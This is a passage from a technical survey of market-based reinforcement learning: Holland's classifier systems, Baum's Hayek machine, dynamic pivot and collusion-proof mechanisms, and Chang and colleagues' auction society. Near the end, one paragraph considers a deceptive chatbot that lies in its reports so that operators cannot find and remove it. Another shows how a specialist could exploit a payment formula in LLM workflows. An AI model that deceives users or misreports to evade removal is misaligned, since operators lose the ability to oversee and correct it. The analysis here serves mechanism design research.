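The "going home" rule gets a share of the reward just for being active when it arrives. A useless rule can do the same. Suppose five rules share a reward of 50, then a sixth becomes active and interferes slightly, lowering the reward to 42. Each rule now gets 7. The sixth rule profits if it bid less than 7, although the agent as a whole has lost 8 and each of the other rules 3. Baum called this a tragedy of the commons, after the pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another cow.

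The payments between rules have the same weakness. Holland considered a parasite, a rule that sends the message a later rule is waiting for without doing the work the later rule needs. He showed that the parasite loses money if it acts in place of the useful rule, because the later rule then usually can't act and pays nothing. He set aside the case where both are active at once. If the later rule pays 14, each gets 7. A useful rule that paid 10 to act would lose 3 every time, and the parasite could bankrupt it.

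An over-general rule can also use what it earns in one situation to win auctions in another where its action is poor. Suppose situations X and Y are equally common, and one rule takes the same action in both, earning 100 in X and nothing in Y. Its average income is 50, so it can keep bidding 50. A rule that earns 30 in Y cannot bid more than 30 for long, so it loses. The agent earns 50 on average when it could have earned 65. A third rule that specialises in X could outbid the over-general rule there and leave it with only its losses in Y, but until the system discovers such a rule, the over-general rule keeps winning in both situations.

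Holland expected the bidding to organise rules into general defaults and more specific exceptions. A default might turn left at any obstacle, while an exception turns right if there is also a wall on the left. When the two have equal strength, the exception bids more because it is more specific, and by winning it saves the default from paying for a mistake. Wilson's *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* reported experiments with a simplified classifier system in which bid competition neither improved performance nor encouraged such hierarchies, and concluded that specificity should not affect what a rule pays. One possible reason is that the exception loses its advantage as the strengths settle. If the default bids a tenth of its strength, the exception bids a fifth, and each earns 50 whenever it acts, their strengths settle at 500 and 250, so both bid 50.

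Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system has no law of credit conservation, which can cause inflation. Payments between rules balance, but the system creates money for every new rule. If it replaces 100 bankrupt rules and gives each replacement 100 units, it adds as much money as 200 rewards of 50. A rule can then stay solvent by selling to new rules that have not yet gone bankrupt, without ever contributing to a reward.

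Finally, classifier systems seldom achieved stable chains of more than a few rules, according to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000). A rule survives only if the bids that follow it are, on average, higher than its own. A human programmer, however, would use high bids to give urgent rules priority. In the landmark-seeking robot of Busquets and colleagues, for example, the Pilot bids high near an obstacle and the Target Tracker then bids lower, so with a bucket brigade the Pilot would have lost money on every obstacle it avoided.

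### Two repairs

Wilson eventually gave up the economy. In 1995 he introduced XCS, a classifier system in which a rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts its payoff, whatever the payoff's size. Each rule stores a prediction and its average error. For each action, XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving more weight to accurate rules, and it usually takes the action with the highest average. It then moves the predictions of the rules that recommended the previous action towards the reward plus the discounted best prediction for the new state. This update is much like the one in Q-learning, the standard method for learning Q-values from experience.

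In the example with situations X and Y, the over-general rule predicts 50 and is wrong by 50 every time, so its fitness is low. XCS also keeps a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of 0 for the same action in Y. In Holland's system that rule would be lost for lack of payoff, but in XCS it outweighs the over-general rule, so the agent takes the action worth 30.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier tried to repair the economy itself. His 1987 thesis described systems called PSALMs, in which sub-agents set their own bids and could also create, connect and modify other sub-agents. Apart from consumption, the total credit changed only when outside reward came in. In 1989 he applied the idea to a neural network, using connection strengths as money. Outside reward strengthened the connections leading into the active output units. An active unit's outgoing connections to other active units gave up some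 of their strength to its incoming connections, so credit passed backwards through the network.

When money is conserved, sub-agents as a group can grow richer only by bringing in reward, but individual sub-agents can still get money they did not earn. Kwee and colleagues note that sub-agents in one of the PSALMs could steal from others and use the money for a while without helping the system.

### The Hayek machine

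Baum added property rights. He named his system after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that market prices bring together knowledge no central authority could collect. Baum's principles owe something to Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, whose *Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed using markets to organise large computer systems.

In a Hayek machine, everything has an owner, trade is voluntary, and whatever one sub-agent pays, another receives. To ensure that everything has an owner, the machine sells the whole world at each auction. Only the owner may act on the world, collect reward from it, and sell it on. An owner that does not want to sell can outbid the others, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

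Baum and Durdanovic describe the version called Hayek3, in which each sub-agent is a small computer program with a balance of money. In every auction, each program simulates its actions on the current world and returns a number that is in effect an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids this number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its full bid to the previous winner, performs its actions, and receives any reward along with the next winner's bid.

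One of their tasks was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can leave. In one puzzle, four evolved sub-agents (here called A to D) earned the following amounts before taxes.

| Auction | Winner | Bid | Income | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 6.749 | 7.369 from B | 0.620 |
| 2 | B | 7.369 | 9.208 from C | 1.839 |
| 3 | C | 9.208 | 13.741 from D | 4.533 |
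| 4 | D | 13.741 | 13.853 from itself | 0.112 |
| 5 | D | 13.853 | 13 in reward | −0.853 |

The bids rose as the puzzle got closer to a solution. D overestimated the reward and lost a total of 0.741 on this puzzle, though it made money on others. The profits add up to 6.251, the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.749, because the payments in between cancel out, however high they are.

Under this accounting, if the best existing bid for the current state is 30, a newcomer has to bid more than 30 to act. It profits only if the reward and the next bid together exceed what it paid, so its actions must lead to something better than the existing sub-agents could have offered. This test of newcomers works only if the next buyer values the state correctly. A buyer that overpays can keep a bad newcomer profitable for a time, but that buyer loses money and eventually disappears.

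Newcomers get their starting money from a parent, so their arrival adds no money to the system. A sub-agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the standard sum, and then takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Varying this share between 0 and a quarter made little difference. A small tax on computing time discourages slow programs. When a sub-agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the machine removes it and returns what is left to the parent. *Economy of Minds* later used a similar cycle of wealth, entry and removal with language models.

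The system starts with no money. A hand-written program called Seed produces random programs for free until one of its descendants earns a reward. The largest reward so far then becomes the standard starting sum.

### Why the right bid is a Q-value

A sub-agent that wins in state s and takes action a earns the immediate reward r, and then sells the next state s′ to the highest bidder there. It breaks even if its bid is

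b(s, a) = r(s, a) + max b(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the bids in the next state. This is the equation for the Q-value with γ = 1. Baum's argument is that the market pushes bids towards this break-even point. If a sub-agent bids more, it loses money and eventually disappears. If it bids less, there is room for a competitor that takes the same action, bids slightly more and still makes a profit. This is why the market price ends up as an estimate of future reward.

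Holland's three-rule chain approaches the same prices, since all three bids end up at 50. But in his system a rule can raise its bid only by accumulating strength. A Hayek machine separates bids from wealth, so a newcomer with an accurate estimate can bid close to the right amount at once if it can afford to. In a small maze with a reward of 100, Kwee and colleagues found that the bids of all the sub-agents converged to 100, while their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951.

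The argument holds only if there is competition at every step. This is a first-price auction, so a sub-agent without close rivals does best to bid just above the runner-up. Suppose a sub-agent can sell one of two states. The first is worth 50 to its only serious buyer, but the next-best bid is 30, so the buyer offers 31. The second is worth 40 to two competing buyers, and each offers 40. The seller will choose the second, although the first is better for the whole agent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention a later version by Chang and colleagues, which uses second-price auctions and includes a proof that a Nash equilibrium of the market gives the best policy.

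Setting γ to 1 also makes a slow route as valuable as a fast one if both end in the same reward. Only the tax on computing and the limits on the number of actions favour faster routes.

Another objection, a practical one, is that selection judges each program's way of acting together with its way of bidding. The Emergent Epistemology Salon (2007), a reading group that discussed Baum's 1998 *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, worried about "agents with good insights but bad business sense". A program that has found a clever sequence of moves but bids too much will go bankrupt, and its discovery will be lost unless it has already left descendants.

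### Blocks World

Baum's main test was Blocks World, a simulated table with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a model of n blocks that the program may look at but not move. The other three stacks contain the same n blocks in random positions, and the task is to copy the model onto the second stack by moving one block at a time. The program earns a reward of n if it declares it is finished when the copy is correct. It gets nothing for a partial copy, a wrong declaration or taking too many actions. Memorising a solution does not help because each problem is new, and with three colours there are about 10^95 possible models of 200 blocks.

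The first Hayek machine, which Baum described in 1996 and in a longer article in 1999, used simple rules similar to classifiers. It learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size, but only with extra rewards for partial progress. A second version used programs resembling machine code. *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* reports that the second version did better than a hill-climbing program and a genetic program, but Baum and Durdanovic later called its programming language ineffective and impossible for humans to understand.

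Hayek3's programs were nested expressions like those in the programming language Lisp, and the system received a reward only at the end. Baum and Durdanovic started with very small problems and increased the size as the success rate rose. In most of their runs they also supplied an instruction called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are already right. After a few hundred thousand problems, the system solved virtually all 100-block problems. The best run solved almost 90% of 200-block problems. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium, after which the system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

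The population had more than a thousand sub-agents, in three recognisable types. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand "stackers" added blocks to it, and "closers" declared the task finished. Almost all of them bid according to a formula close to

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

with slightly different values of A and B. At the start, when few blocks were right, the cleaners won because their B was higher. Once the wrong blocks were gone, hundreds of stackers each simulated a different series of moves, and the one that would place the most correct blocks made the highest bid. Hundreds of sub-agents acted in turn before any reward arrived, far more than in the stable chains of classifier systems. Nobody had told the machine to break the problem into these stages.

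The comparisons look lopsided:

| Method | Largest model solved | Supplied by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hayek3 | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time | NumCorrect |
| Hayek3 | about 50 blocks | nothing extra |
| Neural network | about 8 blocks | NumCorrect and a signal when finished |
| Neural network | 4 blocks | a signal when finished |
| Genetic programming | 4 blocks, 80% of the time | a signal when finished |

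The neural network learned to estimate the value of states from only the top five blocks in each stack. It also evaluated one move at a time, while a Hayek sub-agent could try out a long series of moves before bidding. Some of Hayek3's advantage may therefore come from these longer actions rather than from the market. Genetic programming is a better comparison, because it used the same programming language as Hayek3. Baum and Durdanovic also cite a planning program that solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, but it was given the goal, and all its blocks started on the table, which makes the problem easier.

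NumCorrect helped a great deal. Without it, Hayek3 evolved an approximate version. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, Hayek3 consistently evolved the exact version. But the evolved count ran so slowly that after a week Hayek3 could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

Results on other puzzles were more modest. On Rubik's cube, one run solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30, then stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic explain that as more of the cube is solved, it takes longer sequences of moves to make progress without undoing earlier work, and evolution could not find such long sequences in one jump. On Rush Hour, the machine solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across runs, but never more than nine at once. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles.

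### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking the machine's economic principles. When money entered from outside, whether by design or through a bug, the sub-agents learned to exploit the source and stopped cooperating on the task. The economy collapsed into essentially random programs when taxes removed too much money. These results support the case for conserving money, although the paper gives few figures for them.

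To break property rights, they chose the winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. An owner could no longer keep the world by outbidding everyone else. Under this rule, the machine never solved a problem of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and they took this as evidence that property rights matter.

But a simpler explanation is that random selection would ruin a solution of several hundred steps even if every sub-agent had perfect incentives. Suppose 50 blocks are correct and a thousand stackers are bidding. A stacker that would add another block bids in proportion to 51 and one that would add nothing bids in proportion to 50, so they have almost the same chance of winning. An experiment that left the highest bidder in charge but let others take part of its income would have better isolated the effect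 of incentives.

### Bubbles and other instabilities

In Hayek3, each sub-agent uses a fixed formula to compute its bid from the state of the world. Bids improve because sub-agents with bad formulas go broke. Letting each sub-agent adjust its bid to the prices it gets can produce speculative bubbles, though it might improve bids faster.

Suppose one sub-agent moves a block from the third stack to the fourth, and another moves it back. Each has learned from recent sales to expect the next price to be a little higher than the last. The first buys the world for 10 and sells it to the second for 11, and the second sells it back for 12. After 20 purchases, the price reaches 29. The first sub-agent has made a profit of 1 on each of its ten sales. The second has made 9 on its sales but is left with a world it bought for 29, which earns nothing when the allowed actions run out. The price rose because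 each sub-agent mistook the other's bids for evidence of a reward, even though both followed the property rules and no money was created.

Such a bubble is limited because a sub-agent cannot bid more than it owns, and because the last buyer's loss should lower that buyer's later bids or remove it. A fixed bidding formula also prevents the price from climbing this way, since each sub-agent always makes the same bid for the same arrangement of blocks. In the Rush Hour runs, bids stayed low when the machine was not close to a solution.

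Wealth can cause trouble even without a bubble. *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver* (Schaul, 2005), a thesis that Baum supervised, applied a Hayek economy to a puzzle about pushing barrels around a warehouse. Schaul warned that a sub-agent could get so rich on some levels that it would dominate the auctions for a long time on a level it could not solve. A successful family of sub-agents could also crowd out innovation. He added a special tax to deter sub-agents from winning the world with a high bid and then failing to act.

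Kwee and colleagues found the later Hayek4 hard to reproduce. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that it evolved five rules that together solve Blocks World problems of any size. When Kwee and colleagues wrote those five rules in by hand, their version reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When the system had to discover its own rules, it typically stalled at five blocks. This failure does not refute the original result, because their version was not an exact copy. It allowed one rule per sub-agent, paid a fixed reward of 100 and adjusted bids towards later income to speed up learning. They concluded that keeping a Hayek machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

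They also noticed a drawback to letting newcomers in. In their version, a new sub-agent always bid slightly more than the best existing bid, so every newcomer won and got a trial. But when they started with the five good rules and let sub-agents have children, with mutation switched off, progress became much slower. They thought the newcomers were probably disrupting a solution that already worked.

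### One bit of memory

All these machines chose actions based only on the current state. This fails when two situations look the same but require different actions. Kwee and colleagues give the example of directions to a station, where you turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second. To know which way to turn at a light, you have to remember whether you have already passed one.

They added one bit of memory outside the sub-agents. Any sub-agent could read it, and some could pay for the right to change it. They tested this in a small maze with food in the middle and a starting point on each side. A sub-agent could see only whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, so two squares on opposite sides of the food looked identical, although the right move was east from one and west from the other.

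After about 1,000 attempts, the machine reliably found the food from both sides. The population had at times grown to 1,000 or more sub-agents, but only eight remained. On the left-hand route, the machine made sure the bit was 0 before reaching the ambiguous square, and on the right-hand route it made sure the bit was 1. One sub-agent then moved east if it read 0, and another moved west if it read 1.

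The sub-agent that sets the bit never touches the food. It earns money because the bit is part of the world it sells, and the next buyer will pay 100 for a world in which the bit is set correctly. The solution was slightly wasteful, since one route sometimes set the bit to 1 and then back to 0. The market created little incentive to remove the extra step, because a world that leads to 100 one step later still sells for 100.

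## Truthful payments when one choice leads to the next

In a Hayek machine, each winner collects what the next winner pays, and only competition keeps the bids truthful. Economists have tried to extend the payments of Vickrey and Clarke from one choice to a series. Holding a truthful auction at every step is not enough to keep bidding truthful across the series.

### Losing on purpose

Suppose S1 and S2 each need one turn in control, which is worth 10 to S1 and 8 to S2. The machine sells one turn a day for two days, each in a second-price auction.

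If both bid their full values, S1 wins on day 1, pays 8 and nets 2. If S1 instead bids 0 on day 1, S2 wins and then stops bidding because it has no further use for control. S1 then wins on day 2, pays nothing and nets 10.

Vickrey's proof assumes that a loser gets 0, but here a loser gets another chance tomorrow. Winning today is therefore worth only the difference between acting today and acting tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, this difference is 10 − 9 = 1 for S1 and 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 for S2. If they bid these amounts, S1 goes first and pays 0.8.

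*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) shows that forward-looking bids of this kind produce the best order when every bidder has a single task. It also shows how easily this result fails. Suppose S1 has a new task worth 10 every day, forever, while S2 still has one task worth 8. The best plan never lets S2 act, so S2 has no later turn to wait for and bids its full 8 every day. S1 could win every day at that price, earning 2 a day, or 20 in total after discounting. If it instead lets S2 win once, it can act every day after that without paying, which is worth 90. S1 therefore lets S2 go first, and the total value drops from 100 to 98. S1 would choose to win every day only if its daily task were worth at least 80.

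### Charging for the delay

The dynamic pivot mechanism applies Clarke's idea to the whole future. Let W₋ᵢ(s) be the most that the other sub-agents could expect in total, from state s onwards, if sub-agent i did not exist. When the mechanism chooses action a and the next state is s′, sub-agent i pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(s) − [ Σ vⱼ(a, s) + γ · E W₋ᵢ(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the others. The bracket contains what the others get now, plus the best they could expect later without i, given that a has happened. Sub-agent i thus pays for the setback that today's action causes the others.

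In the two-day example, S2 could get 8 without S1. If S1 acts on day 1, S2 gets only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from acting on day 2. S1 pays the difference of 0.8 and nets 9.2. If S1 waits, it pays nothing but nets only 0.9 × 10 = 9. Honesty therefore earns S1 an extra 0.2, which is exactly what the whole agent gains from the better order, with a total of 17.2 instead of 17.

If there were a third day and a third sub-agent with a task worth 5, S1 would pay 1.25 because it would delay both of the others. In the example with endless tasks, S1 pays 0.8 every day for delaying S2's task by another day. It nets 92 in total, more than the 90 it would get by letting S2 go first.

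Bergemann and Välimäki prove that an honest report is best whatever has happened so far and whatever the others currently know, provided that the others are honest too. Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because other sub-agents can react. If S2 reports an enormous value on every later day whenever S1 wins today, S1 may do better to understate its value.

The same payments can handle sub-agents whose abilities are still uncertain. Suppose an established sub-agent earns 6 every turn, and a newcomer will earn either 10 every turn or nothing, with equal chances. One trial reveals which. The newcomer's first turn is worth 5 on average, but over ten turns, trying it gives an expected total of 77, against 60 for never trying it, because the established sub-agent can take over if the trial fails. The mechanism therefore gives the newcomer a turn and charges it 6. The newcomer loses 1 on average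 that turn and makes 4 a turn afterwards if it turns out to be good, so it needs some starting wealth to get through the trial.

The timing of payments also matters. If a designer collected part of the price later, with interest, most sub-agents would be indifferent, but one that values only today's action could pay too little for it. A sub-agent that expects the machine to delete it tomorrow is in that position.

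### Who pays for honesty

*Optimal Coordination of Loosely-Coupled Self-Interested Robots* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) uses the example of prospectors who each send a gold-digging robot to the same riverbed. A planner knows each robot's rewards and its probabilities of moving between states, but not its current state. At each step, the robots report their states and the planner chooses each robot's action.

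In a worked example, the best plan in one state earns 4 per step for robot 1 and 1 for robot 2, while another plan earns 2 for each. Robot 2 can bring about the second plan by claiming to be in a state where it has no other option. To prevent this, the planner pays each robot whatever the other one earns. Robot 2 then gets 1 + 4 = 5 per step if it is honest and 2 + 2 = 4 if it lies.

With n robots, these payments add up to n − 1 times the total value of the plan. The planner recovers the money by charging each robot a fixed amount, which it calculates from the known starting state before any robot reports anything, so no robot can influence its own charge. Robot 2's charge is 3.8 a step. On average, the payments and charges cancel out.

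But the charge stays the same even if things go badly. In *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, a companion paper, Cavallo and colleagues describe an agent that earns 0.4 a step but ends up losing 0.1 a step indefinitely, because the other agent was unlucky and there is no longer any reward to pass on. If the charge depended on events, agents could lower it by steering the others into bad states. A sub-agent inside a machine can't leave the mechanism, but if its wealth limits its bids, such losses will eventually leave it unable to influence which actions are chosen, through no fault of its own.

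Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, balance the budget exactly at every step. They too start from Groves's payments. Their balanced version extends the expected externality mechanism to a series of choices, and the other participants split the cost of each participant's reward equally. It requires that one participant's information does not directly affect the distribution of another's.

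With three or more participants, the balanced version is open to collusion. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives a one-step example in which an action is worth either 10 or −6 to each of three participants, with equal probability. The action should go ahead if at least two participants value it at 10. Suppose the true values are −6, 10 and −6. If the first two participants collude and both report 10, the action goes ahead, and their combined payoff after payments rises from 1 to 6. The third participant's payoff falls from −1 to −8.

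*A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, proposes an alternative that processes the reports one after another. Whenever a report changes another participant's expected payoff, one of the two pays the other the difference. In the example, an honest participant then gets 3 on average, whatever the other two do. The best possible total is 9, so two colluders together cannot average more than 6.

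| Mechanism | Main assumptions | When honesty is best | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cavallo and colleagues, with the fixed charge | the planner knows every model and the starting state | if the others are honest from now on | balances on average |
| Bergemann and Välimäki | private values, independent information | if the others are honest, whatever they currently know | never a deficit, often a surplus |
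| Athey and Segal, unbalanced | private values | if the others are honest, whatever they currently know | needs outside money |
| Athey and Segal, balanced | private values, independent information | on average, if the others are honest | balances at every step |
| Csóka, Liu and colleagues | private values, independent information | guarantees an average payoff against any behaviour | balances at every step |

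The last two mechanisms calculate payments from the probabilities of what each participant might report. A designer can estimate these probabilities for sub-agents that have been running for a while, but can hardly do so for new ones. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) removes this requirement but gives up some total utility. When a single good is allocated repeatedly, its mechanism reaches about 87% of the maximum.

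### Hidden effort

Sub-agents can also hide what they do. Suppose one can do a job carelessly at a cost of 3, with a 60% chance of success, or carefully at a cost of 4, with a 70% chance. The rest of the machine can detect only whether the job succeeded.

Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork*, which first appeared in 2006, solves this by paying a sub-agent its reported cost plus any change in the project's expected value that results from the outcome it reports. Let x be the difference that success makes to the project. A sub-agent that promises careful work receives 4 + 0.3x if it succeeds and 4 − 0.7x if it fails, which averages 4, its cost. If it secretly works carelessly, it saves 1 but its average payment falls by 0.1x, so it gains from cheating only if x is below 10. In that case the planner would not have asked for careful work, because raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points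 would not have been worth the extra cost of 1.

The same payments reward flexibility. In Csóka's main example, a project has two tasks and earns 20 if both succeed. Candidate A will do the first task for 5. B wants 6, but can still cancel at time 2 at no cost. C and D each have an even chance of completing the second task, at average costs of 2 and 3. C finds out at time 3 whether it will succeed, and D at time 1. The teams have these expected values:

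| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

The planner picks B and D, the more expensive candidate for each task, because B can wait for D's news. If D reports success, the expected value of the project rises from 4 to 10 and D receives 6. If D reports failure, the expected value falls to −2 and D pays 6. B and D also each get a bonus of 1, because removing either one lowers the value of the best team from 4 to 3. The project's owner keeps 2 whatever happens, so the payments need no outside money.

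Csóka calls honesty under these payments "quasi-dominant", which is slightly weaker than dominant. The planner must be able to leave candidates out, and all chance events must happen in a known order, so that nobody can adapt a report to later news. The sub-agents carry all the risk. If D fails, it loses 5 in total, which a sub-agent with little wealth could not afford. Csóka notes that real projects usually involve many small risks that largely cancel out.

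### When one sub-agent knows what another needs

All of these payments depend on sub-agents knowing what each action is worth to them. Suppose instead that only S1 has a camera. The robot can go left or right, and going right is worth nothing to anyone. There are two possible situations:

- In situation A, going left is worth 1 to S1 and 2 to S2, so the robot should go left.
- In situation B, going left is worth 2 to S1 and −5 to S2, so the robot should go right.

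Suppose the mechanism charges S1 an extra amount t if its report sends the robot left. S1 will be honest in situation A only if t is at most 1, and in situation B only if t is at least 2, so no value of t makes it honest in both.

The example shows the difficulty behind the impossibility result in Jehiel and Moldovanu's *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001). S1's information has two dimensions, its own benefit and S2's. If a single number determined both, and S1's benefit rose with the total, a suitable price could exist.

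The impossibility result does not apply to specialists that simply share the reward, even though what one specialist knows often determines what another's action is worth. Suppose S1 and S2 each receive half of the total reward. Going left then earns S1 half of 3 in situation A and loses it half of 3 in situation B. S1 therefore does best when the whole agent does best, and it needs no payment to report truthfully. Honesty is still only an equilibrium, as it is under profit sharing.

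The same problem can arise again when specialists earn money only from their own turns. A specialist that opens a door may have information that the corridor behind it is blocked. If the next buyer lacks that information, the first specialist can still sell the open door at full price.

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found a way around the impossibility. The mechanism chooses the action first, and settles the final payments after the participants have observed their own payoffs. In the camera example, it could pay S1 whatever S2 gained or lost. Sending the robot left would then earn S1 a total of 3 in situation A and −3 in situation B, so S1 would report both honestly. This is easier inside a machine than among companies, because the machine can record the rewards itself. But if the reward arrives only after hundreds of actions, as in Blocks World,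 the final payments can't be settled until then.

Later information can also help keep reports truthful. In *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, Liu (2018) makes payments depend on the history of reports when participants' information is correlated over time. A robot's sub-agents might have such information. If S1 reports a clear path and S2 then reports hitting a wall, S2's report is evidence about S1's.

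### Solving the problem again without each bidder

To calculate dynamic pivot payments, the planner finds the best plan for everyone, and then the best plan without each sub-agent in turn. If ten sub-agents each have ten private states, there are ten billion joint states, and the planner has to solve eleven problems of roughly that size. The chained second-price auctions of Chang and colleagues avoid this work.

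Cavallo and colleagues use a shortcut for cases where only one sub-agent acts at a time and the others' situations do not change until their own turns. The statistician John Gittins showed that the planner can then give each sub-agent an index that does not depend on the others, and always choose the sub-agent with the highest. The index is the best average reward per turn that a sub-agent can offer if the planner may stop using it at any time. The newcomer in the earlier example has an index of about 9.1, because the planner would drop it after one bad turn, so the planner chooses it over the established sub-agent, whose index is 6. The computation at each step, including simulations of what would have happened without each sub-agent, grows only with the square of the number of sub-agents.

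This rarely fits an internal auction. The sub-agents of one robot share a body, so when one drives towards some dirt, it also changes the robot's distance from the fire that another is watching.

Cavallo and colleagues warn that approximate planning, the obvious alternative, can give sub-agents a reason to misreport. In the two-day example, suppose the planner estimates that S2 can still get 6.9 tomorrow instead of the correct 7.2. The price of going first rises from 0.8 to 1.1, so S1 would net only 8.9 and would rather wait for 9. An error in W₋ᵢ(s) does less damage, because it changes S1's payment by the same amount whatever S1 reports.

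A more basic objection is that a designer who can solve all these problems already has a central planner, so the auction adds only the sub-agents' private information. That information may be worth having, but relying on a central planner gives up one of the main reasons for building an agent from simple parts.

### Can sub-agents reveal their Q-values at every step?

In an undated note, *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár describes several chatbots that jointly control one side of a conversation with a person. Each has a private reward that depends on how the conversation ends, and one may want to deceive the user. Huszár asks whether some form of bidding could choose each reply so that every chatbot does best by revealing its true Q-value for every possible reply.

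Because the rewards never change, each chatbot could in principle report its reward for every possible ending once, at the start. The planner would then use the VCG mechanism once to choose among complete plans for the conversation. But there are far too many possible conversations to list, so bidding step by step is attractive.

However, applying VCG to the Q-values at each step does not work. In the example with endless tasks, the true Q-values, assuming the best plan from tomorrow on, are as follows.

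| Who acts today | S1's Q-value | S2's Q-value | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| S2 | 90 | 8 | 98 |

VCG chooses S1 and charges it 8, the amount S2 loses. If it had to pay 8 a day, S1 would rather lie and let S2 finish its task. The dynamic pivot payment is only 0.8, but to calculate it the planner needs to know that S2 could expect 7.2 from tomorrow on if S1 did not exist. That figure is not among the Q-values. Each chatbot would therefore also have to report what it could expect from conversations with each of the others removed in turn. Even its ordinary Q-values depend on what the others will do later, which it cannot work out without knowing their rewards.

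Truthful reports would also offer limited protection against the deceptive chatbot. VCG counts its wishes in the total like every other bidder's, so a strong enough desire to deceive can win. If the operators use its reports to find and remove it, it loses all its future influence by reporting honestly. The payments do not compensate for that loss, so it has a reason to lie.

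## The cloned Vickrey society, 2020

Dynamic pivot payments need a planner that can find the best plan with all the sub-agents, and again with each one left out. Chang and colleagues avoid this requirement. They use Holland's idea that each winner pays the previous winner, but with second-price auctions, and they prove what honest bidding leads to. All their sub-agents are specialists, so the mechanism doesn't have to weigh conflicting objectives.

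### Buying one state and selling the next

Chang and colleagues call the whole agent a society and each specialist a primitive. A primitive consists of a fixed skill, which turns one state into another, and a bidding policy, which computes a numerical bid from the state. Only the bidding policy learns. The skill can be a single move, a ready-made routine such as opening a door, or a computation such as rotating an image.

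Each state is for sale in its own auction. The winner applies its skill, collects any reward, and sells the resulting state in the next auction. Its utility is

Uᵢ(s) = r(s, i) + γ · maxₖ bₖ(s′) − maxⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(s)

The first two terms, the reward and the discounted highest bid for the next state, add up to the winner's income. The last term is the price the winner pays, which is the highest bid from anyone else. Losers get 0.

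Chain, one of the paper's test environments, has six states in a row, from s0 to s5. One specialist moves right and another moves left. The only reward is 0.8, for stepping from s4 to s5. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving right is worth 0.8 at s4 and 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 at s3, because the winner at s3 can sell s4 for 0.8. Moving left from s4 is worth 0.99 × 0.792 = 0.784, since the agent can come back from s3. Honest bids at s4 are therefore 0.8 and 0.784, and the agent moves right.

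In a plain-language account of the work, Chang and colleagues compare ordinary reinforcement learning to a command economy, where a single objective adjusts every parameter. In their market, a specialist only has to learn how much a state is worth to it, given what the next sale will bring, without tracing a reward back through the whole episode.

### Why honest bids are only an equilibrium

Chang and colleagues first prove Baum's observation that the best action wins if every specialist bids its Q-value. The proof doesn't explain why a specialist would bid that way.

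If the designer knows the Q-values and makes winning worth the Q-value of its action to each specialist, Vickrey's proof applies to each auction separately, and honest bidding is a dominant strategy. But a designer who knows the Q-values could choose the best action without an auction.

The utility formula therefore replaces the known Q-value with the income from the next sale. A specialist's valuation now depends on what others will bid, so honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. If the highest bid at s4 is only 0.1, moving right from s3 is worth 0.099, and a specialist that bids 0.792 at s3 may lose money. Bidding Q-values is still a Nash equilibrium, because if all the other specialists do it, the income from the next sale makes a specialist's valuation equal to its Q-value.

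For tasks with a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that bidding Q-values is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out weakly dominated bids, meaning bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The last winner has nothing to sell, so its valuation is just the reward, and honest bidding is dominant at that step. This fixes the valuations one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the start.

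Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), who adapted the scheme for language models, point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that it relies on specialists that care only about the current transaction. A specialist that looked further ahead could exploit the formula. Suppose the right-mover wins at s3 and expects to win again at s4, so it is selling s4 to itself. If it bids 100 at s4, it earns 99 (after discounting) for its first move and still pays only 0.784 for its second. Chang and colleagues have each specialist maximise its immediate utility, so the right-mover ignores revenue from the earlier sale when it chooses its bid at s4.

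### How unequal payments create a bubble

Under the formula, the seller of a state receives the highest bid, while the buyer pays the second-highest. The mechanism has to create the difference, which can mislead the selling specialists.

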